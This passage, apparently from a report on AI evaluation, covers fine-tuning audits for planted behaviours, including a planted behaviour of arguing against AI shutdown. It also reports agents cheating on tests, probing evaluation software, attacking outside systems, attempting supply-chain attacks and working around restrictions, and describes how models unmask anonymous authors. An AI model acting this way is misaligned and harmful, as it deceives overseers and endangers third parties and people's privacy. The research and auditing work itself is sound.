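Here e is the judge's score and M is the model. If a model scores 40 after training 5% of its parameters and 80 after training all of them, R is 0.5. Unlike the measure of recovery for password-locked models, R does not subtract the model's score before training.

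A high R means little without a control model or a control dataset. A control model is a model of similar size that auditors believe lacks the behaviour. If it learns the behaviour just as quickly, the behaviour is probably easy for any model to learn. A control dataset contains examples of a different behaviour, one that auditors don't believe the audited model is hiding. If the audited model learns that behaviour just as quickly, it may learn new behaviours quickly in general.

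In the tests on larger models, p is a fraction of a LoRA adapter, not of the whole model. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that training adjusts while the original ones stay fixed. For a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 parameters, or 25 million in total, an adapter of the size used for the largest models adds 320,000 parameters. Five percent of that is 16,000. A large model has hundreds of such grids, so 5% can mean millions of parameters. That is many more than the 10 to 100 that recovered up to half of the gap in the 2025 experiments, so the results for limited-parameter fine-tuning do not directly confirm those counts.

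### Why too few or too many parameters erase the signal

Training very few parameters teaches neither the suspect model nor the control anything, and R is near zero for both. When all parameters are trained, R is 1 for both by definition. The judge's scores for the two models also move closer together, because full training can teach the behaviour to a model that never had it.

The logistic curve can illustrate what happens in between. In this invented example, a model with a hidden behaviour reaches half of its full score when 4% of its parameters are trainable, while a control needs 20%. The steepness a is 2 for both.

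| Parameters trained | R with hidden behaviour | R for control | Difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.13 |

An auditor who tried only 0.5% or only 50% could miss the difference, particularly with a noisy judge. Training longer would probably have a similar effect to training more parameters, since the control would have more time to catch up.

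### Fabricated code execution in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Kane and colleagues took a behaviour that nobody had planted from Transluce's WeirdChat searches. The searches had found prompts that made the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code. They had found none that made it lash out at the user in anger, after about a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs, after about 920,000. If limited-parameter fine-tuning works, Qwen should need fewer trainable parameters to learn to falsely claim it ran code than to learn either of the other two behaviours.

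The researchers made 500 examples for each behaviour. Before training, Qwen scored at most 1 out of 100 on all three, so the ordinary test prompts did not reveal a difference between them. When the researchers trained 5% of the adapter, R was 0.64 for fabricated execution (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.78) and 0.00 for both control behaviours, anger and drug recommendations. Anger first appeared when they trained 10% of the adapter (R = 0.24), and drug recommendations at 15% (R = 0.11).

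The result agrees with the prompt search, but it could have explanations other than a hidden tendency. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the examples of fabricated execution, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the other two sets, and one model's style may be easier for Qwen to copy. Developers also train models not to abuse users or promote drugs, which could make those behaviours slower to learn in any model. A control model could have tested this, but the experiment used only control datasets. The judge also declined to score 8.6% of the answers about drugs, and the researchers left these out of the averages. If they included the most blatant answers, the scores for that behaviour are too low.

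### Planted behaviours and Gemma's distress

The other tests include both planted and natural behaviours. The table shows which fractions separated the suspect model or behaviour from its controls.

| Model and behaviour | Control | Fraction trained |
|---|---|---:|
| Five Qwen3-8B models with planted behaviours | Matching models without them | 3–10% for most |
| Seven AuditBench models | Qwen3-14B | 10–20% |
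| Gemma3-27b-it, expressions of distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B | 15–25% |
| Gemma3-27b-it, expressions of distress | Answering in Greek, mentioning birds | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, fabricated execution | Anger, recommending drugs | 5–10% |

The five Qwen3-8B models misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. Depending on the model, they endorsed faulty reasoning, left out obvious risks, stopped partway through a list, argued against shutting down an AI system or recommended short-term pleasures over long-term benefits. Kane and colleagues first tried ten prompting attacks but could not use them to distinguish these models from their controls. The attacks mainly tested whether a model would admit to the behaviour or explain it, so other prompt searches might still succeed.

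When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, each of the five models showed its planted behaviour more strongly than its control did. The researchers then trained every model on every behaviour to see whether they could identify which behaviour each was hiding. Four of the five recovered nearly all of their own behaviour and much less of the others. The fifth, which had laziness planted in it, struggled to learn that behaviour, as did the other four. The researchers suspect that the format is to blame, because the laziness task uses lists and the other behaviours appear in ordinary prose.

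The AuditBench experiment used examples that were related to the planted behaviour but did not match it. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples were arguments for releasing powerful AI quickly and dismissing safety checks. For one that invented citations, the examples cited real papers with a wrong author added. All seven models with planted behaviours learned the related behaviours more readily than Qwen3-14B, the model they were built from. An auditor may therefore not need to guess the behaviour exactly, though nobody has measured how close the guess has to be.

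The experiment used the seven of 13 models that passed a screening. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. The six that failed included models trained to flatter users, promote themselves or subtly favour Russia's interests. Screening made the experiment cleaner but left out the faintest behaviours, which would also be the hardest for an auditor to find by other means.

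Gemma3-27b-it gives the best evidence for a natural behaviour, because Kane and colleagues used both kinds of control. Over several turns, Gemma can start to write as if distressed at failing a task. The researchers trained it on examples in which an assistant loses its composure while attempting a puzzle. With 15 to 25% of the adapter trained, Gemma expressed as much distress as it did with the whole adapter trained, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B expressed less than they did with the whole adapter trained.

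In the comparison with control datasets, training 5% of the adapter gave an R of 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for both answering in Greek and mentioning birds. The 0.89 is partly due to Gemma's distress score before training, which R doesn't subtract. That score was 15, against 0 for the controls, and it rose to 35 after training 5% of the adapter and 39 after full training. An untrained Gemma would therefore have an R of 0.38 (15 / 39). Subtracting the starting score gives (35 − 15) / (39 − 15), or about 0.83, which is still far above the controls.

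The figure of 39 is also a questionable point of comparison, because Gemma's distress score under full training peaked at 61 after 20 steps and then fell. Measured against that peak, the score of 35 would give an R of only 0.57. The original R also has a wide confidence interval, from 0.60 to 1.27.

No single fraction worked best everywhere, so an auditor has to try several. In the AuditBench experiment, Kane and colleagues used seven fractions and five repetitions for each of two models, or 70 training runs per behaviour. The runs were short, and the whole experiment took about 72 hours on one AI processor. But an auditor who picks the fraction with the largest difference after seeing all the results may be picking a difference that arose by chance. Choosing the fraction beforehand, by testing models with known behaviours, would reduce this risk if the same fraction also suited the new model.

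### What the auditor still has to know

Kane and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. They did not compare it with other auditing methods in a realistic audit, and they do not know how often it misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method also requires permission to fine-tune the model. A positive result doesn't show which prompts trigger the behaviour, so the auditor may still need to search for them to find out how often users would see it.

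These tests all measure behaviours rather than skills. Qwen can already write an angry reply, and the experiments measure how readily it starts to do so. A low R therefore does not show that a model lacks an ability. To test a skill such as breaking a cipher, the judge would have to score whether the answer is correct, because a small amount of training might produce answers that sound expert but are wrong. Password-locked models would be a natural first test, since researchers could compare a model that hides a skill with one that lacks it.

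Such a test would also need good worked examples, which are much harder to get for a new attack on a cipher than for angry replies. Auditors could use reinforcement learning instead, but the results of Morris and colleagues suggest that the useful number of parameters would then be very different, so auditors would have to rerun the controls with reinforcement learning.

Limited-parameter fine-tuning also requires the auditor to name a behaviour in advance, though not the prompt that triggers it. Agents in the AuditBench experiments did not start with examples of the planted behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require the auditor to know either the behaviour or the trigger. It fine-tunes a harmless reference model to match the suspect model's internal activity, then looks for prompts on which the two still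 differ. The mismatch is larger on prompts related to the trigger, so the auditor still has to include some of these.

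## Evaluation software and access to models: what makes discovery faster

Kane and colleagues needed short training runs for each AuditBench behaviour, and computing is often the quick part of other evaluations too. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff prepare for each time-horizon estimate by setting up access to the model, learning how it behaves, choosing a scaffold using a small development set of tasks and fixing spurious failures. They then run the model six times on every task in a larger test set. These roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to check suspicious runs.

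Faster computing can therefore save only a little of the total. If the runs take up a share f of the time and an evaluator makes them k times faster, the whole evaluation becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If running the tasks takes one day of a ten-day evaluation, running them ten times faster shortens the evaluation to 9.1 days. Larger time savings have to come from speeding up the other work, which is writing tasks, keeping the software working and reading the results.

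### Writing and running a task

To turn an idea into a test, an evaluator has to write instructions, prepare the files and programs available to the agent, and write code to score the result. METR's Task Standard is a shared format for these components, and Lu and colleagues' scientist model wrote its tasks in a simplified version. A shared format saves the most work when evaluators exchange tasks. Suppose five groups, each with its own software, want to use the same 40 sets of tasks. They might have to make 200 conversions without a common format. Using one would reduce the work to 45 pieces, consisting of the 40 task sets and one program per group to read the format.

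A run platform then starts each agent in its own isolated environment, passes messages between the model and its tools, enforces the token limit and saves the transcript. METR built one such platform, Vivaria, in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released its own, Inspect, as open-source software in April 2024. Inspect has ready-made parts for prompts, tools, long conversations and scoring by a judge model, so an evaluator doesn't have to rewrite them for each test. In November 2024, AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of tests that anyone can run on Inspect.

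METR has since moved from Vivaria to Inspect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares scores from the two platforms but gives no figure for time saved. On the same tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. o3's estimated time horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. The difference almost disappeared on a newer set of tasks, where o3 reached 116 and 119 minutes. Changing platform can therefore hide a little of what a model can do, so an evaluator should rerun some old models before comparing new scores with old ones.

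AISI has published measurements of how much its tool optstop saves by stopping repeated runs early. There are no comparable figures for the Task Standard, Vivaria or Inspect.

### Bloom: from a description to a set of tests

Bloom, a free tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, automates more of the work, but it tests behaviours rather than capabilities. The researcher describes a behaviour in a configuration file called a seed, which can also include example transcripts. The tool then goes through four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025).

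In the *understanding* stage, a model reads the seed and explains how the behaviour might arise and why it matters. In *ideation*, it writes detailed scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, including the situation, the user and the subject model's instructions. In *rollout*, a model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the subject calls. It adapts as the conversation develops, and stops when the subject shows the behaviour or the conversation reaches its maximum length. In *judgment*, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

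The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of N conversations in which the score b for the behaviour is at least 7:

E = (1/N) Σ 1(bᵢ ≥ 7)

Anthropic's team used Bloom to build tests for four behaviours, including sabotage on instruction and models favouring themselves in decisions. The team ran the tests on 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in total. It says that designing, refining and generating the tests took only a few days, but this is a rough figure and was not timed against building such tests by hand. The researcher still has to check sample scenarios and rewrite the seed until the scenarios test the intended behaviour.

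Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom against known answers by giving models secret instructions to show ten odd behaviours. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from an ordinary model. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. Scores from the judge model, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. This judge had an advantage because the team had refined the judging prompts partly by correcting Claude models' mistakes.

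The result also depends on which model runs the conversations. For one planted habit, increasing peppiness, conversations run by GPT-5 showed a difference of only 1 point between the altered model and the ordinary one, while those run by other models showed about 6. A low elicitation rate may mean the testing model was bad at bringing out the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri, an automated auditing tool, to explore what a model might do, then Bloom to measure how often it does it.

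Bloom would need changes before it could test most skills, because a capability test needs a real program to attack or a real answer to check. In a Bloom conversation, a model generates the tool results, so an attack that succeeds there has not broken into a real program.

Current models are also poor at the first step, choosing what is worth testing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes an experiment in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

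### Reading the transcripts

A person reading 250 words a minute reads about 20,000 tokens an hour. A transcript of 200,000 tokens would take ten hours, and 1,000 such transcripts would take one person about five working years. Evaluators therefore use software to decide which transcripts to read.

AISI's Inspect Scout runs scanners over a set of transcripts. Each scanner uses a text search or a judge model to look for one thing, such as a refusal or a broken tool. Transluce's Docent has a similar purpose. A researcher can ask a question in ordinary language about many transcripts, and Docent finds and groups the relevant passages. AISI's *Transect* (2026) introduces a tool built on Inspect Scout that turns a single long run into an interactive report. Reviewers can follow what the agent tried and compare the judge model's interpretation with the original text.

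A scanner could reduce the number of transcripts that people have to read. Suppose agents cheat in 100 of 1,000 runs, and a scanner catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest runs. Reviewers would then read 135 transcripts instead of 1,000, made up of 90 real cases and 45 false alarms, but they would miss ten cases of cheating. METR uses a similar process, flagging runs with language models, keyword searches and some manual checks before several people review each flagged run. Neither Transluce nor AISI has published a measurement of how much time Docent, Inspect Scout or Transect saves.

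Transcripts often show that a failure was the test's fault, as when AISI's model B4 kept typing refusals into the tool for submitting flags. Other faults are common too. When METR updated its 170 tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40, almost a third of the set. These tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. METR also added 73 tasks. In the new version, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, and the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance, so they don't show how much ability the faulty tasks alone had hidden.

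### Successes obtained by cheating

Reading only the failures would miss the opposite error, a success that the model did not earn. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examines this error in the institute's capture-the-flag tests. It defines cheating as any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that the agent takes as a shortcut to the goal. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

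A judge model read each run's reasoning and actions. The institute revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms, and used cases that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. Every model tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the rates from the institute's chart.

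| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 is 67 runs out of 475. Even if every run were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models is uncertain. All the rates are lower bounds, because the judge model may have missed some attempts. The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of training matter a lot.

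Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not part of the test, and probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer. One hacking task had a configuration error that made it impossible to solve. The agent wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but the institute says it could have worked against less secure systems. The transcript showed that the agent could plan and carry out steps the task had not asked for, an ability that a failing score alone would not have revealed.

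Asking models about their conduct was unreliable because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, since it often didn't mention the cheating. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Written reasoning can still provide positive evidence. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately. AISI's results suggest giving less weight to the absence of such evidence.

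Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs but cheated in eight of those 50. Its score is 42% if the eight count as failures and about 46% if they are left out. If it hadn't cheated, the agent might still have solved all eight, which would make its true score 50%. Counting cheated runs as failures avoids inflating the score but can hide a real skill, and only new runs with the shortcut removed can show whether the agent has that skill.

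AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations. To the best of its knowledge, no cheating went undetected in those results. The checking slows down its work, and in the worst case cheating can make a result unusable. AISI says this significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It expects the problem to grow as models find ways to cheat that are harder to detect.

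### What access each method needs

Anyone can download an open model and test it with any method, but the developer of a closed model decides which methods an outside evaluator can try.

| Access | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Better prompts and scaffolds, larger token budgets, model-written tests, black-box prompt searches |
| The model's full written reasoning | Checking runs for cheating or signs of deliberate underperformance |
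| The probability of a chosen text | Searches for exact strings, the propensity bound |
| Permission to fine-tune | Removing deliberate underperformance, limited-parameter fine-tuning |
| Activations or parameters | Steering, deception probes, activation oracles, white-box prompt searches |
| A version without safety filters | Measuring dangerous skills that the released version would block |

Even a national institute like AISI does not get full access to every model. It had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning about cheating because it did not have full access to their reasoning. But as a trusted testing partner, AISI is allowed to test some models without their usual protections. In a 2026 exercise with seven models, it switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests. With the filters on, the results would have reflected how well the filters worked as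 much as what the models could do.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, the developer's staff may have been using it for a long time, and a dangerous ability could already have caused harm inside the company. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model, and an evaluator cannot examine those procedures by sending prompts.

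### What evaluators obtained in late 2026

In September 2026, more than 200 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed an open letter calling on all leading AI companies to host independent evaluators. Transluce's *Governance* lists the letter among the work of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs. That month, Transluce published *Some Focus Areas for Embedded Evaluations and How to Approach Them*. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, using its systems and documents, instead of testing the model from outside.

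Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The METR team can see that information and publish its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions.

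METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of an outside assessment published with redactions by the developer. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore learn how much evidence is missing but cannot check METR's interpretation of it, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

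In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of Transluce's agreement. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their full reasoning. They can also examine selected internal tests and many old transcripts. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the assessment, and must approve the staff who take part.

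The pilot will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviours such as deception, manipulation and cheating, rather than search for hidden capabilities. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it can use some of its own tools and tests on the models. It can also request more access and will publicly report which requests OpenAI approved or declined.

Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it finds worrying behaviour in them. The unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions.

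When evaluators work inside a company, less of its sensitive material has to leave. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A developer is likely more willing to show an evaluator a model's parameters or activations on the developer's own machines than to send out a copy.

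### Stronger models need longer tasks

Better software and access don't help if a model can already do every task in the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached 27 hours. METR had warned in May that its older tasks gave unreliable estimates above 16 hours.

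A doubling time of 3.6 months means about a tenfold increase in a year, since 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10. If the trend continued, models would reach about 270 hours by November 2027, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks of skilled work. To time tasks of that length properly, evaluators have to pay people to do them. Timing three people on each of 30 such tasks would take 24,300 hours, or about 12 working years. According to a forum comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the human timings for METR's earlier, much shorter tasks took several researcher-years.

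METR often has to estimate human times instead of measuring them. In January, it had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Having few long tasks also makes the results imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says it is very hard to distinguish levels of capability in this range. If a hidden ability doubled the model's horizon to 24 hours, the new horizon would still be well inside that interval.

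The overall trend in time horizons is more certain than the estimates for single models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But taking people's failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

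Open-ended work is even harder to measure. In November, METR added some open-ended tasks, such as judging philosophical arguments, on which models did worse than people. Platforms for running evaluations save evaluators less time on these tasks than on programming tasks, because people have to score the answers or check the scores.

### Realistic tests need containment

AISI's exercise with seven models also shows why realistic tests can be dangerous. The institute compared two simulated computer networks over 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' underlying skill. The agents ran on virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems, but they could reach outside systems through the internet. AISI later found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action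 against real people and organisations. In October, it published an investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, or tampering with software that other people install.

Other tests have reached real systems. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Transluce has published reports of other models trying to get past bot checks on websites during public benchmark runs. By the end of August, METR's initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

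Cutting off the internet makes tests safer but changes what they measure, because an agent that needs to download a program or look up a recently published flaw may fail at something it could do online. Evaluators can provide saved copies of websites and software, but they have to guess what the agent will need. They can also build simulated networks, which are good for observing what an agent tries to do. AISI used simulations to find that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulated networks are less suited to finding unexpected skills because they mostly contain the weaknesses their builders thought of.

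The container also needs testing. AISI released a sandboxing toolkit for agent tests in August 2025. In March 2026 it released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox. In April it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside one of its sandboxes. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Clues that reveal this kind of information could also help a model recognise that it is being tested. In October the institute announced further security changes to its evaluations and said that work remained.

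### Do public elicitation tools advance capabilities?

Some critics object that research on elicitation does harm whether it succeeds or fails. Evaluators who use weak methods miss capabilities and give false reassurance, but if they publish strong methods, AI companies can use them to make their products more capable, and methods that work on one model will often work on the next. For example, anyone building an agent could copy Fulcrum's handoffs for a search that has nothing to do with safety.

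People often reply that companies already put far more work into elicitation than evaluators do, because they sell the results. METR's experiment with GPT-4 supports this, since OpenAI's post-training had improved the model much more than METR's tools and prompts did. In 2026, METR also found that its general scaffolds did about as well as the companies' specialised ones on its tasks, which suggests that evaluators had little to teach the companies about programming. The argument is weaker for skills that companies have not tried to improve. In hacking or biology, a published elicitation method could also help attackers.

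Defenders of the research also point out that a hidden ability exists whether or not an evaluator looks for it. Someone may find it later in an open model, which its developer cannot withdraw. Governments need to know how much untapped ability current models have before setting limits. These are good reasons to do the research, but not necessarily to publish every prompt. An evaluator can publish a score and describe the general approach, and give the details only to the developer or a government institute. This makes the result harder for other researchers to check, much as readers cannot check the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

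The tools differ in how directly they could raise capabilities. A company can immediately use a prompt that doubles an agent's score. Inspect and the Task Standard mostly make it easier to measure a model, though a company can also use good measurements to guide training. Docent and Inspect Scout can show developers why their agents fail, which helps them build better ones. They also reveal cheating and broken tasks that would otherwise make more published results wrong. The case for releasing these tools openly is much stronger than the case for releasing a prompt that makes a model better at designing attacks.

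### What evaluators still ask for

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that arrangements to embed evaluators "may not amount to much" unless the evaluators have enough access and resources and their findings influence decisions about developing new models. It proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims made by the developer, and publish the outcome.

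*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, calls for continuous assessments instead of short visits, detailed public reports at least every three months, and clear ways to escalate concerns. Transluce's pilot has a route for complaints but lasts only six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. GovAI would begin with monitoring of a company's internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and the alignment of its models, so a separate search for hidden capabilities is not among its first priorities.

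Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter along with access, according to EconoTimes. AISI is concerned that faster model releases would leave outside evaluators without time for the checks that a reliable result needs. METR says it is trying to shorten its one-to-two-week process and is looking for more long tasks that the newest models cannot yet do.

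## Capabilities nobody thought to test

Better access and longer tasks help evaluators measure abilities they already have in mind. Users of GPT-4's base model, the version without chat training, discovered an ability that the usual tests did not cover. The model sometimes named the author of new writing they gave it to continue.

### Naming the author of a draft

Two early reports involved unpublished work. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, tried to use the base model as a writing assistant, and the character it was playing kept insisting that Drexler had written the text. A programmer pasted in two paragraphs of an unfinished blog post, and after about two rounds the model generated a link to her repository of drafts, with her name in it. Both accounts are second-hand, and it is unclear whether a record of either session survives.

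A better-documented test used a forum comment. *Language Models Model Us* reports that a user called janus showed that the base model could identify the writer Gwern Branwen from 300 words. The prompt was the comment followed by "comment by", and the model gave his name a probability of about 92% as the next words. Anyone with access to the base model could rerun the test. Branwen was an easy case, though, because he had posted more than 11,000 comments on the same forum and this one was about language models, one of his usual subjects.

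The model gave another commenter's name a probability of only 6% after her own comment on the page, but that was about 1,100 times the probability it gave her name after someone else's comment. An evaluator who recorded only the most likely name would have counted this as a failure and missed a strong signal.

The forum post *Truesight*, named after users' term for the ability, attributes it to how language models are trained. They learn by predicting the next token, and the best clue to what comes next is who is writing. Training therefore rewards recognising the author, even though nobody set out to teach that skill.

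In April 2026, the same ability turned up in a public chat model. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* describes how the journalist Kelsey Piper gave 125 words of an unpublished column to Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the writer. It also identified her from a school progress report, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who reported that Claude identified her from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel.

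Piper repeated her test in a private session, on a friend's computer and through the API, in case her account details had given her away. Such details did affect the guesses when one reader tried Piper's passages. The model kept guessing writers from a list in the reader's account settings until the reader deleted the list, after which it repeatedly named Piper. Another reader suggested that the model might guess Piper because she is known for playing this game with AI models, which a test on one person cannot rule out.

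### What a controlled study found

A much larger study makes that explanation unlikely. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, used 15,136 peer reviews from the 2020 ICML machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or revealed which of the 3,342 reviewers wrote each one. One of the researchers, who had been a programme chair of the conference, ran this part of the study alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews.

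Each model received one review and a simple prompt, with no web access, tools or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Opus 5.5 for 49% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving Fable the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

Models identify authors partly by associating researchers with their topics. In a separate set of published reviews, Fable identified 80% of reviewers who had cited their own work and 17% of those who had not. The researchers also tested Opus 5.5 on 34 new papers about language technology. When they gave it five keywords and asked for two people who work on the problem, it named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text and the usual question about who wrote it.

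The study shows that the ability is real and extends well beyond famous writers. It used released models, though, so it does not confirm what GPT-4's base model did in the early sessions. An attacker could also combine the ability with other resources. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that searches a pool of candidates for a person's other accounts. It found up to 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct.

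### Why the usual tests would have missed it

Most test suites give a chat model a fixed set of tasks, but the early users let a base model continue their own writing in any direction. Chat training often discourages models from guessing who a user is, and an evaluator who saw such a guess would probably have assumed the model had made it up. Drexler could tell that the guess was right because he had written the text.

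Even a test of author identification could have missed the ability if it used only little-known authors. Fable correctly attributed 4% of new stories by writers without a profile on the book site Goodreads, and all new stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there. Piper's friends who publish little under their own names also stayed anonymous.

The amount of reasoning mattered too. Desai and colleagues asked Fable to rate how familiar it was with Reddit usernames, then tested it on comments from those accounts. The table shows how often it named the right account.

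| Fable's familiarity with the username | Low reasoning effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 89% |

A quick test on little-known accounts would have suggested that Fable could hardly do this. The software around the model could also have hidden the ability. Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used the coding tool Claude Code, but for only 14 when they used the API.

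An evaluator can correct for all of these choices, but only after thinking of the task.

### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that this problem is built into evaluation. Tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, since better elicitation might turn failures into successes. Their example is a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo initially solved 5% of the problems. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, it solved 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

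They give two further reasons why failures are hard to interpret. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task may learn the missing parts from material it reads while working. Evaluators may also not know which abilities to look for, because models learn from different material than people do. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might notice a biological threat that no human expert has considered.

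Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluators will get a warning from weaker "precursor" abilities, since these could appear at the same time as the dangerous ability. Author identification had a precursor. The weaker base model davinci-002 gave the two forum commenters' names very little probability, but about four times as much after their own comments as after each other's. Nobody was tracking this, so it did not serve as a warning.

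Their claim that failures are not strong evidence needs a qualification, because a failed test can be informative. Suppose p is the probability, before the test, that a model has an ability, and d is the probability that the test would reveal the ability if the model had it. If the test never reports an ability that isn't there, the probability after a failure is

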